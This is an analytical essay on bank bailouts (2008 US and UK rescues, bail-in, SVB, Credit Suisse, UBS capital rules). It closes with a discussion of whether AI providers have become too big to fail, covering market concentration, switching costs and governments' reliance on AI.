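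Because every bank got the same terms, the weakest got the largest subsidy. The contracts also let a bank buy back its preference shares at face value whenever it chose, subject to some conditions. If the shares rose to $110, the bank could buy them back for $100, but if they fell to $60, the government could not return them at face value. This right explains a little under half of the $22 shortfall on the healthy-bank scheme. About another quarter was the cost of selling such a large holding, which the government might avoid by waiting. A bank could also halve the number of warrants the government held by raising enough new capital from private investors.

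Private investors got better terms than the Treasury. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs in September and received securities worth $110 for each $100 it paid. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi received only $91 per $100 from Morgan Stanley. The Panel's advisers warned against comparing these deals directly with the Treasury's, and the Treasury could not bargain as hard as Buffett because it wanted nine banks to sign in one afternoon.

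The valuations also bear on whether HSBC refused a worse deal than the one Wells Fargo accepted. Culpepper and Reinke say that the American and British prices were similar for a healthy bank, because the American warrants made up for the lower dividend. But the valuers counted the warrants and still found that Wells Fargo received $1.8 billion more than it gave. The warrants became expensive only after the banks' shares recovered. HSBC would probably have overpaid for capital by selling the government shares with a 12 per cent dividend. Price may therefore have mattered more to HSBC than Culpepper and Reinke allow.

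Bankers seem to have cared a great deal about who their shareholders were. The best example is Barclays, which gave its Gulf investors securities worth $123 for each $100 they put in. On £7 billion, that meant giving away about £1.6 billion to keep the state out. Kovacevich and Dimon also disliked an offer of government capital that was cheap on paper.

The Panel did not value Britain's purchases, but other investors left most of the new RBS shares to the Treasury, presumably because they thought the price too high. Britain got closer to a market rate on the preference shares. In the worked example, raising the dividend from 5 to 12 per cent would raise the value of the shares from $78 to about $93. But RBS was a worse risk than most of the American banks, which would lower the value of its preference shares. Market valuation therefore does not confirm that the United States got the better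 deal, and it could well show that Britain did.

### Adding the guarantees

In *Paulson's Gift*, the economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales (2008) estimated that the American rescue raised the value of the banks' shares and debt by $133 billion and cost taxpayers $112–135 billion. On those figures, the rescue created little or no value and mostly moved money from taxpayers to the banks' investors.

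They later lowered their estimate of the cost to taxpayers. In the version that Lucas quotes, taxpayers lost $25–47 billion, while investors gained $131 billion, almost the same as before. The cost fell largely because they had first assumed that the guarantee covered all the banks' new debt, which it did not. The rescue now had a net benefit of $84–107 billion, which they attributed to a lower risk of bankruptcy. A bankrupt bank loses customers, staff and contracts that a rescued one keeps, so preventing the bankruptcy can help investors by more than it costs taxpayers. Culpepper and Reinke cite a similar range as a benefit to the American economy, but it counts only the effects on the banks' investors and taxpayers.

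Lucas's own estimate is much larger because she counts much more. In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), she puts the direct cost of all the American bailouts at $498 billion, or 3.5 per cent of a year's output. The largest part is $311 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that had guaranteed trillions of dollars of home loans before the government took them over in 2008.

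The estimated cost of rescuing these two companies depends heavily on the method. By 2014 the Treasury had paid them $187 billion and collected $245 billion, a cash profit of $58 billion. But officials who valued the rescue near the time it happened expected enormous losses, because house prices had crashed and might have fallen further.

TARP accounts for $90 billion of Lucas's total. She started from a CBO estimate that the $248 billion paid out by the end of 2008 had cost $64 billion at market values, or about 26 cents per dollar. She then assumed another $100 billion of spending at the same cost per dollar. The Panel's $78 billion for 2008 is close to the CBO's figure, but it is not independent of Lucas, who helped design the Panel's valuation.

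The Federal Reserve's emergency lending ran to trillions of dollars but adds only $21 billion to the estimate, because most of the loans were short-term and well secured. Another $60 billion comes from mortgages that a federal agency insured for too low a fee. Calling this a bailout is more debatable, since the agency was also undercharging home buyers before the crisis.

Lucas did not estimate the cost of the British rescue. Britain charged higher guarantee fees, so it probably gave away less on each pound it guaranteed. A fair comparison would also have to value the Bank of England's secret loans and the Treasury's later insurance of RBS's bad assets. The claim that the United States did better is based only on cash until someone prices all of this in the same way.

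### Costs and benefits outside the accounts

All of these figures leave out most of the harm the rescues were meant to prevent. If doing nothing would have cost Britain anything like the £280 billion of output that Treasury officials feared, a £10 billion loss on RBS was small by comparison. According to HousingWire, the Panel's final verdict on TARP was that America had been through a severe recession but not "a second Great Depression". Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to buying bank shares, because the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale in the same weeks.

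The totals also do not show who gained. Lucas thinks it was mainly the banks' unsecured, uninsured lenders, because shareholders had already lost most of their money. Shareholders benefit earlier, when lenders who expect a rescue charge a bank less interest. In 2006, Lucas and a colleague estimated that the expectation of a rescue for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost the government about $8 billion over ten years. Their rescue in 2008 cost $311 billion by her preferred measure.

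The cheap borrowing also encourages a bank to take more risk, because its lenders no longer charge it fully for that risk. None of the estimates includes the cost of risks that banks took after 2008 because governments had just rescued them. Lucas thinks $498 billion is large enough to ask whether governments could have protected taxpayers better, but small enough that ending bailouts altogether through strict regulation might cost more than it saves.

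## Whether a large bank can be allowed to fail today

After 2008, governments made banks hold more capital and looked for a method of letting a big bank fail without wrecking the economy. Darling and Paulson had no such method in October 2008, when their main alternative to a rescue was ordinary bankruptcy.

The new method is resolution, a legal procedure by which authorities wind down or restructure a failing bank while its essential services keep running. In Britain, the Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank of England this power, and the December 2013 law that brought in ring-fencing added bail-in, which imposes a failing bank's losses on its shareholders and creditors instead of taxpayers. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had been closing and selling ordinary banks since the 1930s, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed it to take over whole financial groups,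 including investment banks like Lehman. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, agreed common principles for resolution in 2011.

### From Friday evening to Monday morning

Preparing for a large bank's failure takes years. Dodd-Frank requires the largest US banks to write "living wills", which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. In Switzerland, the bank writes a recovery plan for saving itself, and its regulator, FINMA, writes a resolution plan in case it can't, as FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* explains.

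Officials usually act after markets close on a Friday, which gives them until Asian markets open on Monday. They must first decide that the bank is failing, which they can do while its accounts still show some capital. In Britain, the bank's supervisor makes that judgement, and the Bank of England then decides whether any private solution remains and whether resolution is in the public interest. In the United States, the authority that licensed the bank, or its federal regulator, closes it and hands it to the FDIC. Taking over a whole group under Dodd-Frank is harder, because the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the president, and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must normally recommend it.

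Over the weekend, officials value the bank's assets and look for a buyer. If they find one, they transfer the deposits and the sound loans to it and leave the shareholders and some creditors with whatever is left. If they need more time, they can move the business into a temporary "bridge" bank that they control. This works well for small and medium-sized banks. A very large bank may have no possible buyer, or its only possible buyer may be one that would be even harder to let fail after the purchase.

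Bail-in is meant for those banks. The National Audit Office's imaginary bank, with £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, shows how it works. Suppose the bank owes £4 billion to holders of bail-in bonds and £92 billion to depositors and other lenders. It then loses £5 billion, which leaves it with £95 billion of assets and £96 billion of debts. The authorities cancel the old shares, write off £1 billion of the bonds and turn the other £3 billion into new shares. The bank now has £3 billion of capital, and its former bondholders own it. If its assets still count as £40 billion after risk-weighting, its capital is 7.5 per cent of that figure, just above the 7 per cent that Basel III proposed. Its depositors have lost nothing and the government has not bought any shares.

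A loss of £9 billion would have used up both the shares and the bonds, so their combined size matters. Since 2022 the FSB's 2015 standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC, has required the world's most important banks to hold capital and bail-in bonds equal to at least 18 per cent of risk-weighted assets. That would be £7.2 billion for the imaginary bank. In many groups the parent company issues the bonds, and the authorities put only the parent into resolution. The subsidiaries can then carry on as normal, which matters because the average global bank has more than a thousand of them in over 40 countries and territories.

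On Monday the bank has to open and make payments. Clearing houses and payment systems must keep dealing with it, and the law briefly stops its trading partners from cancelling their contracts. The bank also needs cash. A bail-in restores its capital but brings in no cash, and customers who have just read about its failure may keep withdrawing their money. The central bank or the government therefore has to be ready to lend, possibly a great deal, until customers calm down.

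### Do investors believe it?

Bail-in can only end the hidden subsidy to big banks if investors believe that governments will use it. The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) tried to measure whether this subsidy had shrunk by comparing the borrowing costs of important banks with those of other firms, after adjusting for risk.

| What the estimate uses | Change since the crisis | Compared with before the crisis |
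|---|---|---|
| Price of insurance against default, compared with other banks | Fell significantly after 2012 | No significant fall |
| Price of that insurance, compared with what share prices imply | Fell substantially after 2012 | Still higher |
| Returns on bank shares | Lower on average | About the same |
| Bond yields | No consistent pattern | Lower for Canada's global banks; no advantage at any time for important banks in the EU |

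Most of the estimates suggest that the subsidy fell from its crisis peak but not below its pre-crisis level. That level is a poor benchmark, though, because investors underestimated how risky banks were before the crisis. The subsidy also depends on both how likely a bank is to fail and how likely the government is to rescue it, so a small subsidy may only mean that investors think the banks are safe.

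Comparing the parent company with its subsidiaries avoids much of this problem, since both belong to the same group. If investors expect a bail-in, they should see the parent's debt as riskier, because the parent's bondholders would lose money while the subsidiaries' lenders were repaid. The gap between the two in the price of default insurance has widened since 2014. Rating agencies also cut the extra credit they gave banks for likely state support by more than one step on their scales. This is good evidence that investors think a bail-in is possible, but when markets are calm and investors are keen to take risks, they charge weaker banks no more for that risk than they charge stronger ones.

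Investors may also be right to doubt that governments would use bail-in during a general panic. In the euro area, financial institutions hold just over half of the reported bail-in debt, including 12 per cent held by banks, so a bail-in could spread losses to other lenders. But households' direct share fell from 18 per cent in 2014 to 6 per cent, which makes it politically easier to impose losses. In comments to the FSB, the industry mostly called resolution credible, while academics were more sceptical, especially about a crisis that hits many banks at once.

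Few large banks had gone through resolution. From 2016 to 2020 authorities resolved three banks that their countries considered systemically important, and governments used public money to support five others. Most cases of state support helped wind banks down in an orderly way, after shareholders and sometimes junior creditors had taken losses.

In its final report, the FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks easier to resolve and had benefited society overall. It admitted in the preface that the evidence was indirect, because so few banks had been resolved. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis: Too-big-to-fail is still with us*, the economist Martin Hellwig (2021) argues that the FSB took too narrow a view of capital. A bank with plenty of capital does not have to sell assets in a hurry after a loss, so it does less damage to everyone else whether or not it eventually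 fails.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Two years later, in March 2023, three American banks and Credit Suisse were in trouble at almost the same time. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion of assets and lent mainly to technology companies and their investors. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Its customers, many of whom knew each other, withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning, without waiting for the weekend.

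Federal insurance covers deposits of up to $250,000, and roughly nine-tenths of SVB's deposits by value were uninsured. A 1991 law requires the FDIC to handle a failure in whatever way costs its insurance fund the least, which would normally have left these depositors with losses. The law has an exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC invoked this exception for SVB and for Signature Bank in New York, and promised to repay every depositor in full.

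The debt guarantee that Paulson offered the nine firms in 2008 relied on the same exception. Congress narrowed it in 2010, so it now applies only to banks that regulators have closed. SVB's shareholders and bondholders therefore got no help, and its managers lost their jobs. The FDIC later estimated that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors cost about $16 billion, and charged other banks for it.

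The SVB rescue was not a bailout like Citigroup's in 2008, but the government still protected companies with millions of dollars in the bank, which are among the creditors best able to judge whether a bank is sound. It feared that such companies would otherwise withdraw their money from other banks on the Monday. Regulators had not required SVB to issue enough bail-in bonds to protect these depositors, because the American version of the TLAC rule covered only the largest banks. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concluded that banks outside the global list can also be systemic.

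The sales of failing banks made the big banks bigger. On 1 May JP Morgan bought First Republic, the third of the American banks to fail. JP Morgan already held more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits, but the limit on deposit share, which Wells Fargo narrowly met in 2008, does not apply to purchases of failing banks. The Bank of England dealt more easily with SVB's British subsidiary, which it sold to HSBC for £1 under the Banking Act before business opened on 13 March, with no loss to depositors or taxpayers.

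### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a much harder case, because it operated all over the world and was on the FSB's list of global banks. It suffered a run in October 2022 and another in March 2023. Depositors left so quickly that emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank were not enough. The government later found that the loans fell short partly because Credit Suisse had too little collateral ready to pledge, according to Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators' Power to Intervene* (2026).

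FINMA had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, built around a bail-in. But on Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the other big Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion Swiss francs (CHF) in UBS shares, less than half of Credit Suisse's market value two days earlier. The government used emergency powers to let the deal go ahead without a shareholder vote at either bank. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* puts the state's guarantee against losses at CHF 9 billion and its backstop for emergency loans at up to CHF 100 billion. UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses on the guaranteed assets. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, debt designed to absorb losses before other bonds.

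| | What the sale did | What a bail-in would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received about CHF 3bn of UBS shares | Wiped them out |
| AT1 bondholders | Lost about $17bn | Wiped them out |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Lost nothing | Turned them into shareholders |
| The state | Guaranteed CHF 9bn of losses and backed emergency loans | Backed emergency loans |

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said resolution was not used because she feared the economic fallout and did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank (BusinessLIVE (2023)). FINMA, the regulator, has since said that the bank's separate emergency plan for keeping its essential Swiss services running was also unsuitable, because that plan alone could not have protected either those services or financial stability abroad (AWP, *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS*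 (2026)).

In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed the collapse of Credit Suisse mainly on years of mismanagement at the bank and found that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis. But it criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that let the bank report a stronger capital ratio than the ordinary rules would have produced. UBS (2026) concludes from this that regulators could have acted sooner if they had enforced the existing rules. That may be true, but UBS has an interest in the argument because it is fighting stricter rules.

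### The bondholders go to court

Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion, while its AT1 bonds were written off and the bondholders, who would rank ahead of shareholders in a bankruptcy, received nothing. FINMA and the government say that the bonds' terms allowed this and that investors should have known it. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with about 3,600 investors and annulled the write-off. It found that the bank had still met its capital requirements, so the event that would trigger a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred.

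FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which had not ruled on the bonds by late 2026. SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme* reports that a US appeals court dismissed a separate claim for about $370 million in July 2026, because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and had immunity. Japanese investors have also started an international arbitration. It is unclear who would pay the investors if they win in Switzerland. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, thought the annulment might or might not leave UBS liable for billions.

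Switzerland's Supreme Court has backed the government on other parts of the rescue. It upheld the use of emergency powers when it rejected a claim for state liability, according to the lawyers Feller and Frey (2026) in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*. In September 2026 it ruled that the finance ministry could cancel or cut the bonuses of senior bankers at Credit Suisse. The bonus ruling is a weak guide to the bond case because it rested partly on existing law about banks that receive state aid.

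The dispute matters for future rescues because a bail-in depends on the same kind of order. An authority has to impose billions in losses over a weekend, using hurried valuations, and courts may review its decision for years. Officials who expect this will find a sale more attractive than a bail-in.

### A failure of the tools, or a better bargaining position?

The Swiss rescue of Credit Suisse can be seen as a failure of resolution. Governments had spent more than a decade preparing to make creditors pay for a failing global bank, but Switzerland, the first to face the choice, decided not to. It protected holders of tens of billions of francs of bail-in bonds, put public money at risk and relied on emergency law. It also merged the country's two biggest banks, much as the British government had allowed Lloyds TSB to take over HBOS. Keller-Sutter's reluctance to go first is especially worrying,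 because any finance minister would rather let another country try it.

The FSB reached the opposite conclusion. In its review of the 2023 failures, it said that the framework had given the Swiss "an executable alternative to the solution that they deemed preferable" (FSB (2023)). The FSB was judging its own framework, so it is not neutral, but the theory of outside options supports its argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials expect a disorderly collapse to cost the country CHF 200 billion and a resolution, including its risks, to cost CHF 30 billion. Without a resolution law, a buyer can demand nearly CHF 200 billion of help before the government does better by refusing. A resolution law lowers that limit to CHF 30 billion, so it can save the state money even if nobody ever uses it.

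This seems to describe how the state dealt with the owners of Credit Suisse. They would have received nothing in a bail-in, so they had little reason to complain about getting CHF 3 billion. In 2008 the British government bought new shares in RBS and left the old shareholders with part of the bank, whereas the Swiss state bought no shares. Its guarantee had cost taxpayers nothing by the time UBS gave it up, along with the backstop, in August 2023.

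The argument works less well for UBS, the party the state most needed to persuade. The threat of resolution would have restrained UBS only if the bank believed the government would carry it out, and Keller-Sutter's own explanation suggests that UBS had reason to doubt this. UBS got the guarantee and the backstop, bought Credit Suisse for far less than its book value, and recorded an accounting gain of about $29 billion. Its profit was smaller, because much of that gain went on absorbing Credit Suisse. But UBS was in roughly the position of the banks in Jensen's version of the game of chicken, in which the banks know that the state always does better by paying.

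Even a bail-in would have needed the state's help. According to a Reuters report by Jones, the FSB's review found that the authorities would probably still need public money in such cases to make temporary loans. A loan against good collateral puts taxpayers at much less risk than buying a bank's shares, but the government still has to act.

### UBS after the takeover

Switzerland now has one global bank, UBS, instead of two, and the bank's balance sheet is about twice the country's annual output. The government responded mainly by proposing that UBS hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. A parent bank can pay for a subsidiary partly with borrowed money. Suppose it holds $60 billion of capital against foreign businesses worth $100 billion. If they lose $70 billion of their value, the last $10 billion comes out of the capital meant to protect its business at home. If it held $100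 billion against them, even a total loss abroad would leave its capital at home untouched. The parent could also sell a subsidiary at a low price in a crisis without weakening itself, which Credit Suisse had found difficult.

The government wanted full backing. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament chose 90 per cent, and on 24 November a lower-house committee agreed by 13 votes to 12, after rejecting full backing by 17 to 7 (Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS*). UBS calculates that the 90 per cent rule would require about $16 billion of extra capital. As of early December, the full lower house planned to debate the bill on 16 December. If the lower house changes the terms, the bill will return to the upper house and the dispute will run into 2027. According to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*, the Social Democrats may try to force a referendum if parliament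 weakens the rules.

UBS has hinted that it could leave, and one American shareholder publicly urged it to in October. Under Culpepper and Reinke's theory, this threat should work, because UBS earns a large share of its money abroad, as HSBC did. So far it may have helped to bring the requirement down from 100 to 90 per cent, and Reuters has reported that UBS expects no more than symbolic concessions. One reason the threat has not achieved more may be that HSBC could refuse capital in 2008 and stay where it was, while UBS would have to move its headquarters or merge with a foreign bank. Another is that Swiss politicians, having just watched one global bank collapse, may fear having to rescue UBS more than losing it.

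UBS is also contesting a second set of proposals, which the government published in August 2026. They would require big banks to prepare a minimum amount of collateral for emergency loans and would let FINMA intervene earlier and impose fines. UBS supports preparing the collateral but opposes having to hold more cash and similar assets, and it wants the right to challenge FINMA's interventions in court.

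In September 2025 FINMA thought that UBS could be resolved but that the bank's emergency plan could not yet be carried out (*UBS resolution report*, 2025). On 25 November 2026 it approved UBS's recovery plan and repeated that a bail-in could work, provided the state supplied large emergency loans. It also wants clear legal powers to order the sale of the bank, whole or in parts. A sale would be harder than in 2023 because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS.

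## The case for and against comparing AI providers with banks

Since 2025, several writers have argued that governments are coming to depend on AI providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, the way they depend on big banks. Their usual example is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The comparison with banks tends to merge three kinds of government dependence. The first is financial. If lenders, suppliers and pension funds would lose heavily in a provider's collapse, it is hard for a government to let the provider go bankrupt. The second is dependence on the service. If banks, hospitals or ministries cannot work without a system, it is hard to stop using it, even if the company that runs it is thriving. The third is lost capacity. If officials no longer do the work themselves and could not take it back, both of these become harder. Changing a provider's owners or terms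 also becomes harder, since officials may no longer know enough to judge what they need.

### Shares, loans and orders

AI companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. Zhang's *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* describes deals from 2025 in which the chipmaker Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, and Oracle would spend billions on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would lose a customer, and Nvidia would lose an investment and some sales. Savers would lose money too. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, keeps 9.4 per cent of its $157 billion of shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index that a few technology companies dominate.

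In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from looking too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. He wrote the essay weeks after an OpenAI executive suggested a government "backstop". He gives three reasons for the impression. First, the AI boom has pushed up the stock market, and presidents fear a crash. Second, OpenAI has signed deals with so many companies and foreign governments that plenty of powerful people would plead for its survival. Third, AI increasingly looks like a utility and a strategic resource. A government might want to protect only the industry, not OpenAI itself, but Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's collapse.

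The impression that an AI company is too important to fail helps it in two ways. Politicians hesitate to end the favours it needs on energy, building permits and copyright, and investors put in money more readily if they expect the state to save the company. The second benefit would be a version of the hidden subsidy that big banks get when lenders expect a rescue.

Leicht doubts that the government would rescue an AI company. He argues that governments save companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their share prices. The US government rescued carmakers in 2008–09 to protect jobs in a politically important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make claims about AI's strategic value harder to believe. Much of the AI spending has only been promised, and other companies could use the chips and data centres that already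 exist. AI is also unpopular, so a bailout would lose politicians votes.

*AI Isn't Too Big To Fail*, an angry 2026 essay by Zitron, compares mortgage debt in 2008 with recent data-centre debt. Americans owed nearly $9 trillion on their mortgages in mid-2008, and investors had bet trillions more on whether they would repay. American data-centre credit deals came to $178.5 billion in 2025, about 2 per cent of the mortgage figure. This comparison understates data-centre debt, because it sets one year of new deals against decades of accumulated loans. Zitron also reports that banks and investors eventually wrote off about $218 billion on the most notorious mortgage securities, not much more than the 2025 data-centre deals. The size of the debt therefore matters less than who holds it. In 2008 the holders were banks with very little capital, and nobody knew which of them had lost the most.

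Falling share prices alone would hurt many people without forcing a government to act. Exxon Mobil was about 5 per cent of the S&P 500 in 2008, Zitron notes, and its value sank for years without a bailout. Borrowing is the better warning sign. On 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers about investors' growing use of borrowed money, which was interacting with high share prices and optimism about AI (FSB 2026). If banks and insurers turn out to hold a lot of AI debt, the comparison with 2008 will be much closer. But the government would then be rescuing the banks again, which it could do without saving the AI provider.

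### When the service stops

Governments rescued banks in 2008 mainly to keep payments and credit going, so the comparison with AI providers is closer when it is based on the services they supply than on their share prices. In *If the AI bubble does burst*, Bhardwaj makes the argument about services for Britain, where the government wants AI in schools, hospitals, courtrooms and passport offices. He argues that once people's healthcare and finances rely on one company's system, that company becomes as hard to let fail as a bank.

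It would then be running a critical AI system, meaning one whose sudden loss would stop a service that a government or economy cannot do without. There is not much evidence that any existed by the time of the latest surveys. The best figures come from finance, and they are getting old. FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports what British financial firms told their regulators:

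| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that an outside supplier had put in place | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model suppliers' share of all the suppliers that firms named | 18% | 44% |
| Uses from outside suppliers that firms rated highly material | – | about 16% |
| Uses of large general-purpose models that firms rated highly material | – | 12% |

Firms' reliance on outside suppliers was growing quickly, but mostly for work they could manage without. The FSB thought that financial firms made little use of generative AI in critical functions. In late 2025, Zhang answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI in general was a critical function. Few authorities were measuring the share of critical functions that used AI, but it is probably higher now, because both judgements are a year or more old and firms have since had much more capable systems to choose from.

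Regulators' actions since then support the same conclusion. On 13 July 2026 British regulators began overseeing the first four "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All four are listed as cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and the list includes no company that mainly makes AI models. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the choice but said ministers might have to add particular AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the European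 Union named 19 technology companies as critical to its financial sector in November 2025.

Cloud companies also matter for AI, because most customers reach AI models through them. A bank that keeps models from two providers as a backup could still lose access to both in a single outage if they run on the same cloud.

### How a fault spreads

Banks pass their troubles to one another through loans and panic, but AI systems can fail together simply because many customers use the same model. Each customer may have sensibly picked the best model, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out, but a fault or outage then reaches all of them at once. Changing provider may not remove the problem entirely. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models that different companies developed separately can still share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

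*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models the problem mathematically for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Its main result is that a group of agents built on one model carries a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a costly mistake on any day. The bank will see about ten mistakes a day and can budget for them. Suppose also that on one day in 100, a fault in the underlying model makes every agent go wrong. On that day the bank has 1,000 mistakes, or 10,000 if it runs 10,000 agents. If it moves half the agents to a second model with unrelated faults, it has a bad day twice as often, but almost every bad day affects only half the agents.

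Insurers find it hard to cover losses that hit many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a manager at Aon, an insurance broker, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price thousands of losses from a single provider's failure. The paper also notes that if a regulator pulled a model from the market, every customer would be affected at once. In 2026, two US government orders did take AI systems out of use.

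An AI failure would still not spread as fast as a bank panic. A fault in one model harms the people who use it, whereas in 2008 a rumour about one bank could bring down another that had done nothing wrong.

### Could customers switch in time?

In October 2008 nobody could have moved RBS's customers to another bank over a weekend, because the other banks were in trouble too. Customers of a failed AI provider would have several others to choose from. The table gives the best model listed for each of five companies in May 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of ability into one index.

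| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 |
| Moonshot (China, open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 152 |

Only about four points separate the four American companies, and the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's models gained about eight points between August 2025 and April 2026, so a customer who moved from the first company to the fourth would have lost about four months of progress. All five companies have released newer models since, which may have changed the gaps.

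Estimates of how many customers each company has are much further apart. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In July 2026 the use of leading AI models scored about 1,150, and the largest provider had 19 per cent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a combined 80 per cent of the market. Even if the three were the same size, their shares alone would produce a score of more than 2,100.

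The lower figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its users find switching unusually easy and seem to like cheap models, since Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of its activity. Akimitsu warns that OpenRouter is a single platform and doesn't cover the whole market. A government department with a long contract and a security approval for one supplier is probably more like the customers behind the 80 per cent figure.

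The index for leading models, calculated by the developers' country instead of by company, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 up to July, because almost all of these models now come from the United States and China. A European ministry can choose among several American providers, but one decision in Washington could affect all of them. There is even less choice further up the supply chain, where TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need and ASML makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Losing either company would stop new data centres, but existing ones would keep running.

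Open-weight models offer another way out. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. The price is that they trail the best closed models, by an amount that depends on who measures it:

| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
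| yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | 3.4 months for the model GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, furniture-assembly problems | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the general lag at three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up. The true lag could be nearer eight months than four. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

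Even an eight-month lag is short for most public services. If a ministry was content with the best model available last spring, an open model can probably do the same job by winter. The lag matters more in contests such as cyber defence, where an opponent may have the newer model. A Western defence ministry may also be unwilling to rely on open models, most of which come from China.

To switch AI providers, a financial firm needs a rival model that is good enough and has passed its internal reviews. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how a firm can identify the best alternative in advance. The firm scores each model on the ability it needs, finds the best one from a different provider and notes how many points it would lose by switching. A two-point loss is tolerable, but a ten-point loss may not be. In the language of the 2008 negotiations, the firm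 is measuring its outside option. The new model would still need operational, security, legal and risk reviews before anyone could use it. A firm that has done these beforehand may be able to switch in an afternoon, but otherwise the reviews could take months.

The remaining providers would also need enough capacity for the failed provider's customers. If three equal companies together held 80 per cent of the market and one stopped operating, the other providers would have to handle over a third more work. Providers already ration their services at busy times, and Zitron reports that Anthropic tightened its limits during American morning hours. The failed company's data centres would be idle, but someone would have to negotiate a deal to use their chips.

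### Officials who no longer do the work

Having several providers does not help a government that wants to stop using AI for a task altogether, because it then needs people to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument that those people may not be available. It focuses less on any one company than on what happens to the state as AI replaces human work throughout society.

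Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and interpret the law. Police officers can refuse an order, and a government that impoverishes its workers loses revenue. They compare a state that no longer needs its citizens to "rentier" states, which live on oil money and can ignore their people. If AI companies came to produce most of a country's output, the government would depend on their profits as a rentier state depends on oil.

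By Fred Block's reasoning, a state that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would protect them even without lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues add pressures that banks never exerted. A country that gives up AI in defence or administration may fall behind one that does not, and an automated office costs less to run. Politicians might keep the formal power to decide but rely on AI systems to draft legislation and explain existing law, and checking those systems could require more AI.

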